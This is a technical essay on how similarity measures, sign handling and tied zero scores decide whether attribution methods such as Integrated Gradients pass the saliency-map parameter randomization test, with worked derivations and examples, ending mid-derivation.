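# How similarity measures and the treatment of sign decide the outcome of saliency randomization tests

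## The randomization test and the choices behind a verdict

An attribution map, also called a saliency map, is an array of scores, one for each feature of an input, that measure how much each feature matters to a model's output. For an image classifier the features are usually pixels, so the map has the same shape as the image and one can view it as a picture. Researchers have proposed using such maps to debug models, find outliers in data and work out which relationship between inputs and outputs a network has learned.

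A saliency map can look convincing even if it depends very little on the network. An edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image, uses no network or training data, yet its output can closely resemble a saliency map. The parameter randomization test checks whether a map depends on the network's learned weights. The experimenter replaces those weights with random numbers and computes the map again for the same image. If the map does not change, it cannot reflect what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed this test and a second one, which retrains the network on shuffled labels. The paper's results are still the usual basis for claims that one attribution method passes and another fails.

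A randomization test checks whether a saliency map has changed, and the answer depends on whether the values keep their signs, how they are rescaled, and which similarity measure is used. In the 2018 experiments, these choices alone decided whether Integrated Gradients, a widely used method, passed or failed.

### The attribution methods

$S(x)$ denotes the logit, the score that a network gives to one class on input $x$ before any conversion into probabilities. The discussion below involves seven methods.

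- The gradient map is $\partial S/\partial x$. A pixel's score is the rate at which $S$ changes when that pixel changes slightly.
- Gradient × input multiplies the gradient map by the image, pixel by pixel: $x \odot \partial S/\partial x$.
- Integrated Gradients (IG) needs a baseline $\bar{x}$, an input that stands for the absence of any feature, usually a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from $\bar{x}$ to $x$ and multiplies the result by the difference between the two. Write $x_t = (1-t)\,\bar{x} + t\,x$ for the point a fraction $t$ of the way along that line, and $\nabla S$ for the gradient map. Then

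$$E_{\mathrm{IG}}(x) = (x-\bar{x}) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla S(x_t)\, dt.$$

- SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image many times, computes a map for each noisy copy and averages the maps.
- Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient with one alteration. Whenever the backward pass crosses a ReLU, the unit that outputs $\max(0,z)$, it sets the negative gradient entries to zero.
- GradCAM works on the last convolutional layer. It weights each of that layer's feature maps by the feature map's average gradient, adds them up and keeps only the positive part, which gives a coarse heat map.
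- Guided GradCAM multiplies the GradCAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map to recover pixel-level detail.

The factor $x$ in gradient × input, or $x-\bar{x}$ in IG, is the input multiplier. It depends only on the image and the baseline, so randomizing the weights does not change it.

### How the test runs

The experimenter computes a map for the trained network, re-initializes some or all of its weights, and computes a second map using the same method, image, and class. Adebayo and colleagues drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution, then repeated the experiments with a uniform distribution and got the same results.

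The test randomizes weights in two ways. Cascading randomization replaces the trained weights one layer at a time, starting at the output layer and keeping every earlier replacement, until no trained weights remain. This produces a series of maps whose similarity can be plotted against depth. Independent randomization re-initializes a single layer and keeps the trained weights in all the others, which isolates the map's dependence on that layer.

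A map from the middle of a cascade comes from a hybrid network, with trained layers below and random ones on top. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that this map should still partly resemble the original. The network can be written as $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the trained lower layers and $g$ is the randomized rest. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, no choice of $g$ can make the whole network respond to it, so an accurate method will score that pixel near zero both before and after randomization. Randomizing a single layer can also change less than expected. Binder and colleagues randomized one late convolutional layer in ResNet-34, an image classifier with skip connections that copy activations past a layer, and found that the map stayed largely the same. The class scores before and after also correlated,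 so the network had not changed much. The argument about trained lower layers no longer applies at the end of a cascade, when every weight has been replaced.

### From two maps to a verdict

A verdict comes out of a chain of four steps: compute the two maps, preprocess them, score their similarity, and compare the score with a reference. In symbols, let $f$ be the trained network, $f'$ the randomized one and $E$ the attribution method. Let $p$ be the preprocessing, $s$ the similarity measure and $r$ the reference score. The test computes

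$$s\big(p(E_f(x)),\; p(E_{f'}(x))\big)$$

and sets the result against $r$. A method passes if the score falls close to $r$ and fails if it stays well above.

The experimenter has to choose $p$, $s$ and $r$. The options for $p$ include taking the absolute value of every score, rescaling the map to a fixed range, dividing it by its typical magnitude, and leaving it unchanged. The measure $s$ may compare the rank order of the pixels, their values, or their local texture, and two maps can agree in one of these respects and disagree in the others. Zero may be the wrong choice for $r$, because two maps of the same image can resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the learned weights, such as the input multiplier. An experimenter can therefore reverse the verdict by changing $p$, $s$ or $r$, even with both maps held fixed.

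### The 2018 experiments

In the NeurIPS study, Adebayo and colleagues mainly tested Inception v3, a deep image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They randomized it in 17 stages, re-initializing the filter weights, biases and batch-normalization variables of one block at each stage. They ran the same tests on two smaller networks, a convolutional network and a multi-layer perceptron, using MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing).

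They scored similarity in four ways:

- Spearman correlation on absolute maps. This is the Pearson correlation of the pixels' ranks, after the experimenter has discarded the signs.
- Spearman correlation on signed maps, which the authors call "diverging".
- The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares means, variances and covariance in small windows and averages the result.
- HOG similarity, the Pearson correlation between the histograms of oriented gradients of the two maps. These histograms record which way the edges run in each part of a picture.

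The study applied both Spearman versions to all the networks, but SSIM and HOG similarity only to the ImageNet maps, because those two measures suit natural images and the small datasets have a somewhat artificial structure. A calibration with random noise gave scores close to zero on every measure. The study set no numerical cut-off between pass and fail, so its verdicts rest on the shape of the curves and the appearance of the maps.

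| Method | Measure | Map after randomization | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation, Guided GradCAM | overall | stays similar | fail |
| Gradient, GradCAM | overall | changes | pass |
| IG, gradient × input | Spearman, absolute maps | stays similar | fail on this measure |
| IG, gradient × input | SSIM | stays similar | fail on this measure |
| IG, gradient × input | HOG similarity | stays similar | fail on this measure |
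| IG, gradient × input | Spearman, signed maps | falls to about zero | pass on this measure |

It is easy to see that Guided Backpropagation fails the test, even without a similarity measure. Adebayo and colleagues applied it to a network that estimates a child's age from a skeletal X-ray, once with trained weights and once with completely random weights, and the two maps looked almost identical.

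There was no such agreement for IG and gradient × input. The paper gave these methods neither a pass nor a fail, and described "a visual perception versus ranking dichotomy". The map from a random network still visibly shows the object in the photograph, but its signed ranking of the pixels has nothing in common with the original ranking.

Both observations are correct, and the paper's linear model, $f(x) = w \cdot x$, shows fairly clearly how they fit together. The gradient is $w$, so random weights give a gradient map of white noise, and the gradient passes the test. IG gives $(x-\bar{x}) \odot w$. (The paper prints $w/2$, which must be a slip because IG scores add up to $f(x)-f(\bar{x})$, but a constant factor changes no correlation.) With a black baseline, replacing $w$ with random weights $w'$ gives the map $x \odot w'$, which is a noisy copy of the photograph. Bright pixels tend to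 get scores of large magnitude and black pixels get exactly zero, whatever the weights, but the sign of each score depends entirely on $w'$. The original and randomized maps therefore still look similar if signs are discarded, because the photograph is visible in both, while their signed rank correlation is near zero because the signed orderings are unrelated.

The multiplier is not the only route by which the image can get into a map. The paper also works through a network with a single 3×3 filter $w$, a ReLU, and a sum over all positions. Away from the border, its gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

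$$\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\, w_{kl},$$

where $a$ is 1 wherever the filter's output is at least zero and 0 elsewhere. So the gradient at a pixel depends only on the nine on-off values around it. Across an evenly lit surface those nine values are the same at every pixel and the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern changes, and the gradient changes with it. A random filter will therefore trace outlines as well, even though nothing in this map multiplies by $x$. Adebayo and colleagues only conjecture that something similar happens in networks with many layers, and the plain gradient did pass on the networks they trained.

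### What became of the split

Later papers have tended to leave out one half of this result or the other. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, write that IG fails the sanity checks on images, and blame the input multiplier. But their own results on an Inception model depend on the similarity measure. Under cascading randomization, SSIM for IG without the multiplier was little more than half its value with the multiplier, which supports their diagnosis. Spearman correlation, however, dropped to about zero for both versions as soon as they randomized the last layer. They used very few images (single examples, with averages over ten as a check), so the exact values deserve little weight, but the pattern matches the 2018 result, in which the full version of IG looks bad on SSIM and good on rank correlation.

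Binder and colleagues state that "these tests were performed on unsigned attributions", and that IG passes if the signs are kept. The quoted claim is wrong about the NeurIPS study, which reports signed rank correlations for every architecture and dataset, but it fits an earlier workshop paper by some of the same researchers, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). The workshop paper's only measure was Spearman correlation on absolute maps, averaged over 200 images per dataset. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) objected to the missing signs in their reply, *A Note about*, and the longer NeurIPS study was written partly to answer them.

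The verdict on the gradient had already changed between the workshop paper and the NeurIPS study. The workshop paper reported that on Inception v3, rank correlation for both the gradient and IG declined at first but then held up remarkably well as the randomization went deeper. Its abstract concluded that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. In the NeurIPS study, the gradient is one of the two methods that pass outright.

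Reviews of the field usually describe the test without mentioning a similarity measure. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) calls sensitivity to the parameters a necessary but not sufficient condition for a correct explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise says that the map "should change substantially" and that a method that passes may still be uninformative. Both are right that passing is not sufficient. But calling sensitivity necessary is a problem when no measure is specified, because IG violates the condition on three measures and satisfies it on the fourth.

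Recent papers differ in the similarity measures they use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) runs the cascading test on an image classifier called HiT and scores the same maps with both absolute rank correlation and Pearson correlation. The Pearson scores are higher. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) tests SEAMS, a method that produces a soft mask over the important region of an image. Over 100 ImageNet images, the masks from trained and fully randomized models have a mean Pearson correlation of 0.278, a mean cosine similarity of 0.357, and a mean overlap of the selected regions (intersection over union, at a threshold of 0.5) of 0.042. The paper interprets all three as low agreement. That may well be right, but the same pairs of masks score 0.042 on overlap and 0.357 on cosine similarity, and we can't tell whether 0.357 is low without knowing the cosine similarity of two unrelated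 masks of the same photograph.

The parameter randomization test has no standard similarity measure or preprocessing method. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of evaluation metrics, sorts the metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups, one of which is this test. Its entry for the test names SSIM and correlation, then allows "any suitable similarity metric". The accompanying list of candidates includes cosine distance, mean squared error, Spearman and Kendall rank correlation, overlap of the top-ranked features, SSIM and mutual information. For preprocessing, the review suggests min-max scaling or division by the root of the average second moment, but also allows any other suitable method. It adds that few of the metrics in the literature have a clear threshold for what counts as a good explanation.

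## Signed maps, absolute maps and what a sign means

Before comparing two attribution maps, an experimenter has to decide whether to keep the signs of the scores. The right choice depends partly on what the signs mean, which differs between attribution methods.

### What a negative score means

In a gradient map, a pixel's score is positive if making the pixel slightly brighter raises the logit, and negative if it lowers the logit. The sign doesn't tell us whether the pixel is evidence for the class. For example, if a network recognizes a black cat partly by its dark fur, the gradient on the fur tends to be negative, even though the fur supports the prediction.

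Gradient × input and IG come closer to measuring evidence for or against a class. IG scores add up to the difference in the logit between the image and the baseline, so a pixel with a positive score contributes an increase in the logit and one with a negative score contributes a decrease. Gradient × input scores can be read the same way in a linear model, or in a ReLU network without biases, with an all-zero input as the baseline.

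The sign can therefore depend on what zero means. Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.1 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the gradient there is −4. Gradient × input gives −0.4, so compared with black, the pixel's small amount of brightness counts against the class. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026), which compares explanations from 11 image classifiers, uses a scale from −1 (black) to 1 (white). On this scale, the pixel's brightness is −0.8, the gradient halves to −2, and the score is +1.6. Zero is now mid-grey, and compared with mid-grey, the pixel's darkness counts in favour of the class. Both scores are correct, but they have opposite signs for the same network and image. Signed maps are comparable only if they use the same scale and baseline.

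Guided Backpropagation is harder to interpret. It removes negative signals at every ReLU, so the signals that reach the first layer's units are never negative. Negative scores in the finished map come from that layer's negative weights. A negative score means that brightening the pixel would reduce the activity of first-layer units that the method has kept. The logit might not fall, because the method discards the paths through which those units reduce it.

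GradCAM produces no negative scores, because its final step is a ReLU. A region that counts against the class therefore looks the same as a region with no influence. Guided GradCAM takes its signs from the Guided Backpropagation map. Adebayo and colleagues also describe VarGrad, which is related to SmoothGrad but takes the variance of the maps from noisy copies of an image instead of their average. VarGrad's scores cannot be negative, because a variance cannot be.

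### Merging the colour channels

A colour image has three values per pixel, so a gradient map has three scores per pixel. Most displays and comparisons need one, and the way an experimenter merges the three can remove the sign. Take a pixel with scores (0.2, −0.9, 0.1) for red, green and blue, and then reverse all three signs:

| Merging rule | Original pixel | Signs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −0.2 | 0.2 |
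| Euclidean norm | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Largest absolute value | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Largest signed value | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Only the average across channels changes sign when the scores do, but it lets a strong positive score in one channel cancel a strong negative score in another. The norm and the largest absolute value stay the same when the signs are reversed. The largest signed value hides a negative score whenever another channel is positive.

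Binder and colleagues list the norm and the average as two versions of the gradient method. If an experimenter uses the norm, a "signed" correlation compares only magnitudes, because merging the colour channels this way removes the signs. Cedro and Chlebus avoid this problem by converting all their images to a single grey channel.

### Three meanings of "absolute"

A paper that reports an absolute correlation could be describing either of two calculations, and a third situation gives non-negative maps with no such calculation at all:

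- The experimenter takes the absolute value of every score and then correlates the two maps: $\rho(|A|,|B|)$.
- The experimenter correlates the signed maps and then takes the absolute value of the result: $|\rho(A,B)|$.
- The attribution method only produces non-negative scores, as GradCAM does, so an ordinary correlation is already a correlation of non-negative maps.

An example with eight pixels shows how far apart these can be. Let

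$$A=(0,0,0,0,1,-2,3,-4), \qquad B=(0,0,0,0,1,2,-3,-4).$$

The two maps have the same magnitudes everywhere and opposite signs at the sixth and seventh pixels. To compute the signed Spearman correlation, rank the scores from lowest to highest and give tied scores their average rank. The four zeros share rank 4.5, which is also the mean rank. Subtracting it leaves

$$(0,0,0,0,2.5,-2.5,3.5,-3.5) \quad\text{and}\quad (0,0,0,0,2.5,3.5,-2.5,-3.5).$$

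The products of these numbers sum to 6.25 − 8.75 − 8.75 + 12.25 = 1, and the squares sum to 37 in each map, so the correlation is 1/37, or about 0.03. If we take absolute values first, both maps become (0,0,0,0,1,2,3,4) and the correlation is 1.

The table below adds a comparison of $A$ with its own negative. The last row shows the effect of setting negative scores to zero, as GradCAM's final ReLU does.

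| Spearman calculation | $A$ and $B$ | $A$ and $-A$ |
|---|---|---|
| Signed maps | 0.03 | −1 |
| Absolute maps | 1 | 1 |
| Absolute value of the signed correlation | 0.03 | 1 |
| Negative scores set to zero | 0.17 | −0.33 |

Correlating absolute maps ignores every change of sign, even at a single pixel, whereas taking the absolute value of the correlation coefficient ignores only a reversal of the whole map. Setting negative scores to zero deletes that part of the map.

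Recent papers don't always make clear which calculation they use. The maps in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) are signed, and the scores of the image patches add up to the logit. The paper reports an "absolute rank correlation" and an "absolute Pearson correlation coefficient". The second phrase suggests taking the absolute value of the coefficient, but the first could mean either that or a rank correlation between absolute maps. The rank correlation between absolute maps is perhaps more likely, because the paper says it follows the 2018 methodology, in which the absolute version ranks absolute maps. If so, the paper's two curves differ in how they treat sign as well as in whether they use ranks or values, and either difference could explain the higher Pearson scores.

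Cedro and Chlebus are clearer. They re-initialize ten randomly chosen layers and define degradation as one minus the absolute correlation between the maps, which by its wording means the absolute value of the coefficient. Their gradient saliency maps must have contained negative scores, although they describe gradient saliency as a magnitude. The evidence comes from a metric they introduce, Dual-Polarity Precision, which averages the share of the positive score that falls inside an annotated region and the share of the negative score that falls outside it. A map with no negative scores gets zero for the second share. On chest X-rays where the annotated region covers 1.4% of the image on average, GradCAM scores about 0.01, as we would expect of a non-negative map, while gradient saliency scores about 0.50. A non-negative map could reach 0.50 only by putting its entire score inside the annotated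 region, and the highest-ranked pixels of the gradient maps almost all lie outside it.

Only one of their two measures takes sign into account. They argue for Dual-Polarity Precision because common pooling methods make negative scores "contribute by magnitude rather than acting as counter-evidence". But in their randomization test, a map that turned into its exact negative would have zero degradation and count as unchanged.

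An absolute coefficient also has a positive average for unrelated maps, since chance correlations above and below zero no longer cancel. For two unrelated maps of $n$ independent pixels, the average is roughly $\sqrt{2/(\pi(n-1))}$. That is 0.004 for a 224 × 224 map and 0.12 for a 7 × 7 grid, which is GradCAM's resolution on a ResNet with 224 × 224 images. This matters for the degradation results, where GradCAM scores lowest in all eight models tested. On a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, the scores are 0.904 for GradCAM and 0.998 for the gradient, which correspond to absolute correlations of 0.096 and 0.002. Chance and the difference in resolution could explain that gap, but not the results for the other seven models, where GradCAM's absolute correlations lie between about 0.31 and 0.47.

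### Why the mean signed correlation is zero

In the 2018 experiments, signed correlations for the gradient, gradient × input and IG dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. On Inception v3 the three curves coincide. A simple argument shows that the average correlation would be zero in any case, so the drop is not strong evidence that all three maps depend on the learned weights.

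The logit is $S(x)=v\cdot h(x)+b$, where $h(x)$ is the output of the last hidden layer and $v$ holds the output weights for the explained class. The argument has four steps.

1. Draw $v$ from a distribution that is symmetric about zero, so that $v$ and $-v$ are equally likely. A normal distribution with mean zero has this property.
2. Suppose that the attribution map changes sign when the logit does. If $B(v)$ is the map for output weights $v$, this means $B(-v)=-B(v)$.
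3. Reversing the sign of one map reverses the sign of its correlation with another, so $\rho(A,-B)=-\rho(A,B)$. This is true of both Pearson and Spearman correlation, because negating a map reverses its ranking.
4. Every draw $v$ with correlation $\rho$ therefore has an equally likely partner $-v$ with correlation $-\rho$. The two cancel, and the mean over draws is zero.

The bias $b$ doesn't affect the gradient, so we can ignore it. The argument doesn't depend on $h$ either. Once the output weights are random, the mean signed correlation is zero whether the lower layers are trained, random or very simple.

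The gradient meets the condition in step 2 because the gradient of $-S$ is minus the gradient of $S$. Multiplying gradients by the input or averaging them doesn't change this, so gradient × input, IG and plain SmoothGrad also meet the condition.

Reversing the signs of the output weights negates the gradient, but it doesn't generally negate the Guided Backpropagation map. In a network with one hidden layer and two active units, with input weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and output weights $(1,-1)$, the gradient is $w_1-w_2$. Guided Backpropagation drops the negative output weight and returns $w_1$. When the signs of the output weights are reversed, the gradient becomes $w_2-w_1$, but Guided Backpropagation returns $w_2$. If the two units detect similar patterns, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are similar maps. Both can then correlate positively with the original map, so the mean correlation need not be zero.

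GradCAM meets the condition until its last step, the ReLU. If the weighted sum of feature maps is $(2,1,-1,-2)$ over four positions, the map after the ReLU is $(2,1,0,0)$. Reversing the signs before the ReLU gives $(0,0,1,2)$, which highlights the other half of the image. Their Spearman correlations with an original map of $(2,1,0,0)$ are 1 and −0.89, so they no longer cancel exactly. The signed measure therefore gives the gradient, gradient × input and IG an advantage over Guided Backpropagation and GradCAM that has nothing to do with what the network has learned.

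### A map that always shows the photograph

A simple network shows how misleading a mean of zero can be. Its hidden layer sums the brightness of all the pixels, and its logit is that sum times a single output weight $v$. Gradient × input then gives the map $v\,x$, the photograph times a constant. In the trained network $v=1$, and we redraw $v$ from a symmetric distribution.

If the new weight is positive, the map is the photograph again and its correlation with the original is +1. If the new weight is negative, the map is the photograph's negative and the correlation is −1. The correlation averages 0 over many draws, so the method passes perfectly by that measure, even though every map is still the photograph or its negative.

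A method that produced pure noise would also have a mean correlation of 0, but the standard deviation would be about 0.004 for maps of 224 × 224 pixels, compared with 1 for the brightness map. Experimenters need to report the spread along with the mean, because the mean alone does not distinguish the two methods.

The spread has to be measured over repeated draws of the weights. Averaging over many images with one random network is not enough, because all the images share the same $v$. For the brightness map, they would all give +1 or all give −1, so the results would look perfectly consistent. A few draws don't help much either. With three, the mean can only be ±1 or ±1/3, and all three draws agree in a quarter of cases.

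Averaging $|\rho|$ over draws distinguishes the brightness map, which scores 1, from noise, which scores about 0.004. This works only if the absolute value is taken before averaging, because the mean of $\rho$ is 0 for the brightness map.

The symmetry argument applies to cascading randomization, but not to a test that randomizes a single lower layer and leaves $v$ unchanged. It also does not generally apply to maps that explain a softmax probability, because with more than two classes, reversing the sign of every logit does not simply reverse the sign of a probability's gradient.

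The experimenter must also explain the same class before and after randomization, as Sundararajan and Taly do in their visualizations. If the experimenter instead explains whichever class the random network ranks highest, that class's logit is nearly always positive, so there are few negative draws to cancel the positive ones. In the brightness example with ten classes and independent output weights, the chosen weight is negative only if all ten are, so the mean correlation rises from 0 to 0.998.

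Binder and colleagues prove a related result for ReLU networks without positive biases. If a logit is positive, and the method preserves the total score as it passes scores back through the layers, then the positive scores on the input outweigh the negative ones in total. This is because a ReLU unit is only active if its positive inputs outweigh its negative inputs, so a positive total stays positive as it is passed back. The result holds for both trained and random weights. It is compatible with the symmetry argument, because half of the random draws give a negative logit. But if the experimenter only looks at positive logits, the trained and random maps may well both be mostly positive.

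### Which comparison to use

The main reason to keep signs is that reversing one changes what a reader should conclude. If IG gives a shadow on an X-ray a positive score for a disease, the shadow raised the disease's logit, whereas a negative score means the shadow lowered it. Comparing absolute values treats these as the same explanation. Sundararajan and Taly object to absolute values for this reason and recommend displaying positive and negative scores in separate channels. In their pictures of a handwritten 8, parts of the digit switch from positive to negative as the network becomes random.

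The shuffled-label test of Adebayo and colleagues gives some independent support. For gradient × input and IG, the visible changes were mostly in the signs, while the shape of the digit remained. The weights in this test were trained, not drawn from a symmetric distribution, so the symmetry argument doesn't explain the change. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

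Binder and colleagues also object to absolute maps because magnitudes can survive randomization. A large activation times a random weight tends to give a large contribution, whether positive or negative. They prove a version of this for a single neuron with normally distributed weights. If two groups of inputs are equally large and every activation in one is at least ten times every activation in the other, their formula gives the weaker group about a 3% chance of making the larger contribution. The regions that strongly activate the lower layers will therefore tend to keep large scores, and in an absolute comparison this counts as a failure of the attribution method.

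Keeping the signs in the maps doesn't guarantee that the similarity measure will use them. The maps (1, 2, 3, 4) and (−4, −3, −2, −1) have opposite signs at every pixel, but their signed Spearman correlation is 1 because the order is the same. The correlation of their absolute values is −1, so taking absolute values doesn't always raise the similarity score. Adebayo and colleagues computed SSIM and HOG similarity on maps that still had their signs, and on both measures the IG maps looked similar before and after randomization.

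The case for comparing absolute values starts with the many people who only want to know which parts of the image the model uses, and who are often shown a heat map of absolute values. Ignoring the sign is quite reasonable for the plain gradient, where it only indicates whether brightening or darkening a pixel would raise the logit. The results of Cedro and Chlebus also suggest that signs are a poor guide to where the object is. On all three of their datasets, the gradient, IG and GradientSHAP (a variant that averages over random baselines) had Dual-Polarity Precision scores of about 0.5, which is what randomly placed signs would give. The signs may still be correct, because part of an object can lower the logit and part of the background can raise it.

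A signed comparison tests whether the learned weights determine which pixels raise the logit and which lower it, while an absolute comparison tests whether they determine where the large scores are. For IG the two results can differ, as the linear model in the 2018 study shows. Someone who sees only an absolute heat map needs the absolute result, which a near-zero signed correlation doesn't provide.

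## Spearman correlation, shared zeros and the dispute over Integrated Gradients

In their workshop paper, Adebayo and colleagues used only Spearman correlation because they thought an attribution map is useful mainly for how it ranks the parts of an input. In June 2018 Sundararajan and Taly, two of the three researchers who introduced IG, replied that the high correlations reported for IG had little to do with the networks. Their argument depends on how Spearman correlation treats pixels that score exactly zero.

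### Ranks and ties

For two maps with $n$ pixels, the ranks run from 1 for the lowest score to $n$ for the highest. If pixel $i$ has rank $r_i$ in one map and $s_i$ in the other, the Spearman correlation is

$$\rho=\frac{\sum_i (r_i-m)(s_i-m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i-m)^2\;\sum_i (s_i-m)^2}},\qquad m=\frac{n+1}{2}.$$

Tied scores each receive the average of their ranks. If every pixel in a map has the same score, the Spearman formula gives 0/0. *Playing the network backward* (2026), which compares attribution methods on three image classifiers, sets the correlation to zero in that case.

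Spearman correlation depends only on the ranks of the scores, so squaring every score in a non-negative map doesn't affect it, even though the picture changes a great deal. It also doesn't depend on where the pixels are, so shuffling the pixels of both maps in the same way has no effect. Shifting a finely grained map sideways by one pixel can lower its correlation with the original from 1 to nearly 0, although a viewer would hardly notice the shift.

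Spearman correlation counts faint pixels as much as strong ones. If the strongest 1% of pixels keep their exact ranks after randomization and the other 99% are shuffled, the correlation is only 0.03. If the strongest 1% instead become the weakest 1% and all the others keep their order, the correlation is 0.94, even though the pixels a viewer would have noticed in the original map are now the faintest.

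Spearman correlation falls to −1 when a ranking is reversed, so two maps with a low score can still be related. *Playing the network backward* reports a correlation of −0.502 between the absolute maps that Grad-CAM++, a variant of GradCAM, produces for the trained and randomized ResNet-50. Many pixels that ranked high before randomization rank low after it, so the two maps are still clearly related.

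### What shared zeros do to the correlation

With a black baseline, IG gives every black pixel a score of zero, whatever the network. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, so any two networks' IG maps for the same image agree on all of those pixels.

For example, the absolute maps (0,0,0,0,1,2,3,4) and (0,0,0,0,4,3,2,1) rank their four non-zero pixels in opposite orders. Each zero gets rank 2.5, which is 2 below the mean rank of 4.5. When the deviations from the mean rank are multiplied pixel by pixel and summed, the four zeros contribute 16 and the other pixels 11. The squared deviations sum to 37 in each map, so the Spearman correlation is 27/37, or 0.73, whereas it is −1 on the four non-zero pixels alone.

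The Spearman correlation has a simple formula for large maps. Let a fraction $p$ of the pixels be zero in both absolute maps, and let the other scores be independent and free of ties. Dividing the ranks by $n$ makes them run from 0 to 1 with a mean of 1/2.

1. The zeros occupy the lowest ranks and share the average, $p/2$. The ranks of the other pixels are spread evenly between $p$ and 1, with an average of $(1+p)/2$.
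2. In both maps, the zeros are therefore $(1-p)/2$ below the mean and the other pixels are on average $p/2$ above it. The non-zero scores are independent, so only these two group averages contribute to the covariance: $$p\left(\frac{1-p}{2}\right)^2+(1-p)\left(\frac{p}{2}\right)^2=\frac{p(1-p)}{4}.$$
3. The variance of the ranks contains the same term plus the spread among the non-zero pixels, $(1-p)^3/12$. The total is $(1-p)(1+p+p^2)/12$.
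4. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives $$\rho=\frac{3p}{1+p+p^2}.$$

If the non-zero pixels have a rank correlation $c$ of their own, the same steps give

$$\rho=\frac{3p+c\,(1-p)^2}{1+p+p^2}.$$

| Share of pixels that are zero in both maps | Other pixels unrelated ($c=0$) | Other pixels in opposite order ($c=-1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.2 | 0.48 | −0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
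| 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 0.996 | 0.993 |

When two saliency maps are both zero at the same 80% of pixels, their Spearman correlation can only vary between 0.97 and 1, so any effect the weights have on the map can change the correlation by at most 0.03.

Sundararajan and Taly found the same effect by simulation. They drew pairs of random positive vectors with 784 entries, the size of an MNIST image, and set a growing number of the same entries to zero in both. When half the entries were zero, the correlation was already above 0.8.

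Scores close to zero have a weaker effect than exact zeros because they don't tie. If the same pixels, a fraction $p$ of the total, fill the bottom ranks in both absolute maps and the rankings are otherwise unrelated, the correlation is $3p(1-p)$. It peaks at 0.75 when $p=0.5$ and falls to 0.48 at $p=0.8$.

### Why signed maps escape

In a signed map, zeros rank above the negative scores and below the positive ones. If there are as many negative scores as positive ones, the zeros get the mean rank and contribute nothing to the covariance, however many there are. If the non-zero scores in the two maps are independent, they also contribute nothing on average, so the average correlation is zero.

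The balance of signs matters. If a fraction $a$ of the non-zero scores is positive in one map and a fraction $b$ in the other, the correlation of otherwise unrelated maps is

$$\rho=\frac{3p\,(2a-1)(2b-1)}{1+p+p^2}.$$

If two maps share the same 80% zeros and their non-zero scores are independent, their Spearman correlation is 0.04 when 60% of the non-zero scores are positive and 0.63 when 90% are. Shared zeros can therefore inflate a signed comparison too when both maps are mostly positive, as may happen if the experimenter only explains classes with a high logit.

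The result also depends on using average ranks. Many textbooks give a shortcut for Spearman correlation, $1-6\sum_i d_i^2/(n^3-n)$, where $d_i$ is the difference between a pixel's two ranks, but it is exact only when there are no ties. For unrelated signed maps with balanced signs, it gives $p^3$ (0.51 at 80% zeros) instead of 0. Code that breaks ties by pixel position makes the same error, because it ranks the zero pixels in the same order in both maps.

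### The experiment on MNIST

Sundararajan and Taly tested IG on a convolutional network trained on MNIST, with a black image as the baseline. They used cascading randomization, drawing new weights from a truncated normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01. At each stage they compared the new IG map with the original in three ways and averaged the results over 50 randomly chosen images.

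- On absolute maps with every pixel included, as in the workshop paper, the correlation stayed close to 1.
- On absolute maps restricted to the pixels that are non-zero in the image, it dropped sharply as soon as they randomized the output layer, and levelled off at about 0.4.
- On signed maps with every pixel included, it dropped to 0.

These numbers are consistent with the formula for absolute maps, which gives a correlation of 0.99 when $p=0.8$ and $c=0.4$. Randomizing the network lowered the correlation on the digit itself from 1 to 0.4, but with the black background included, the correlation fell only to 0.99.

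### Why the correlation stops at 0.4

Sundararajan and Taly attribute the plateau at 0.4 to the input multiplier. Shared zeros can't explain it, because the comparison excludes those pixels. They argue that once the output layer is random, the gradient is effectively a random vector, and the IG map is the image multiplied by that vector. To test this, they multiplied the same image by two separate random vectors and correlated the absolute values over the non-zero pixels. The average correlation was 0.424, with a 99% confidence interval from 0.413 to 0.437, which is about where the curve comparing the trained and randomized networks levels off. By absolute rank, then, the two networks' maps are no more alike than two random vectors multiplied by the same digit.

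Logarithms show where such a number comes from. Let $u$ and $v$ be the two random vectors. Taking logarithms doesn't change the ranks of positive numbers, and it turns the product into a sum:

$$\log|x_iu_i|=\log|x_i|+\log|u_i|,\qquad \log|x_iv_i|=\log|x_i|+\log|v_i|.$$

The two maps share the term $\log|x_i|$, and their other terms are independent. If $V_x$ is the variance of $\log|x_i|$ across the pixels, and $V_u$ is the variance of $\log|u_i|$ and of $\log|v_i|$, the correlation between the two sums is

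$$\frac{V_x}{V_x+V_u}.$$

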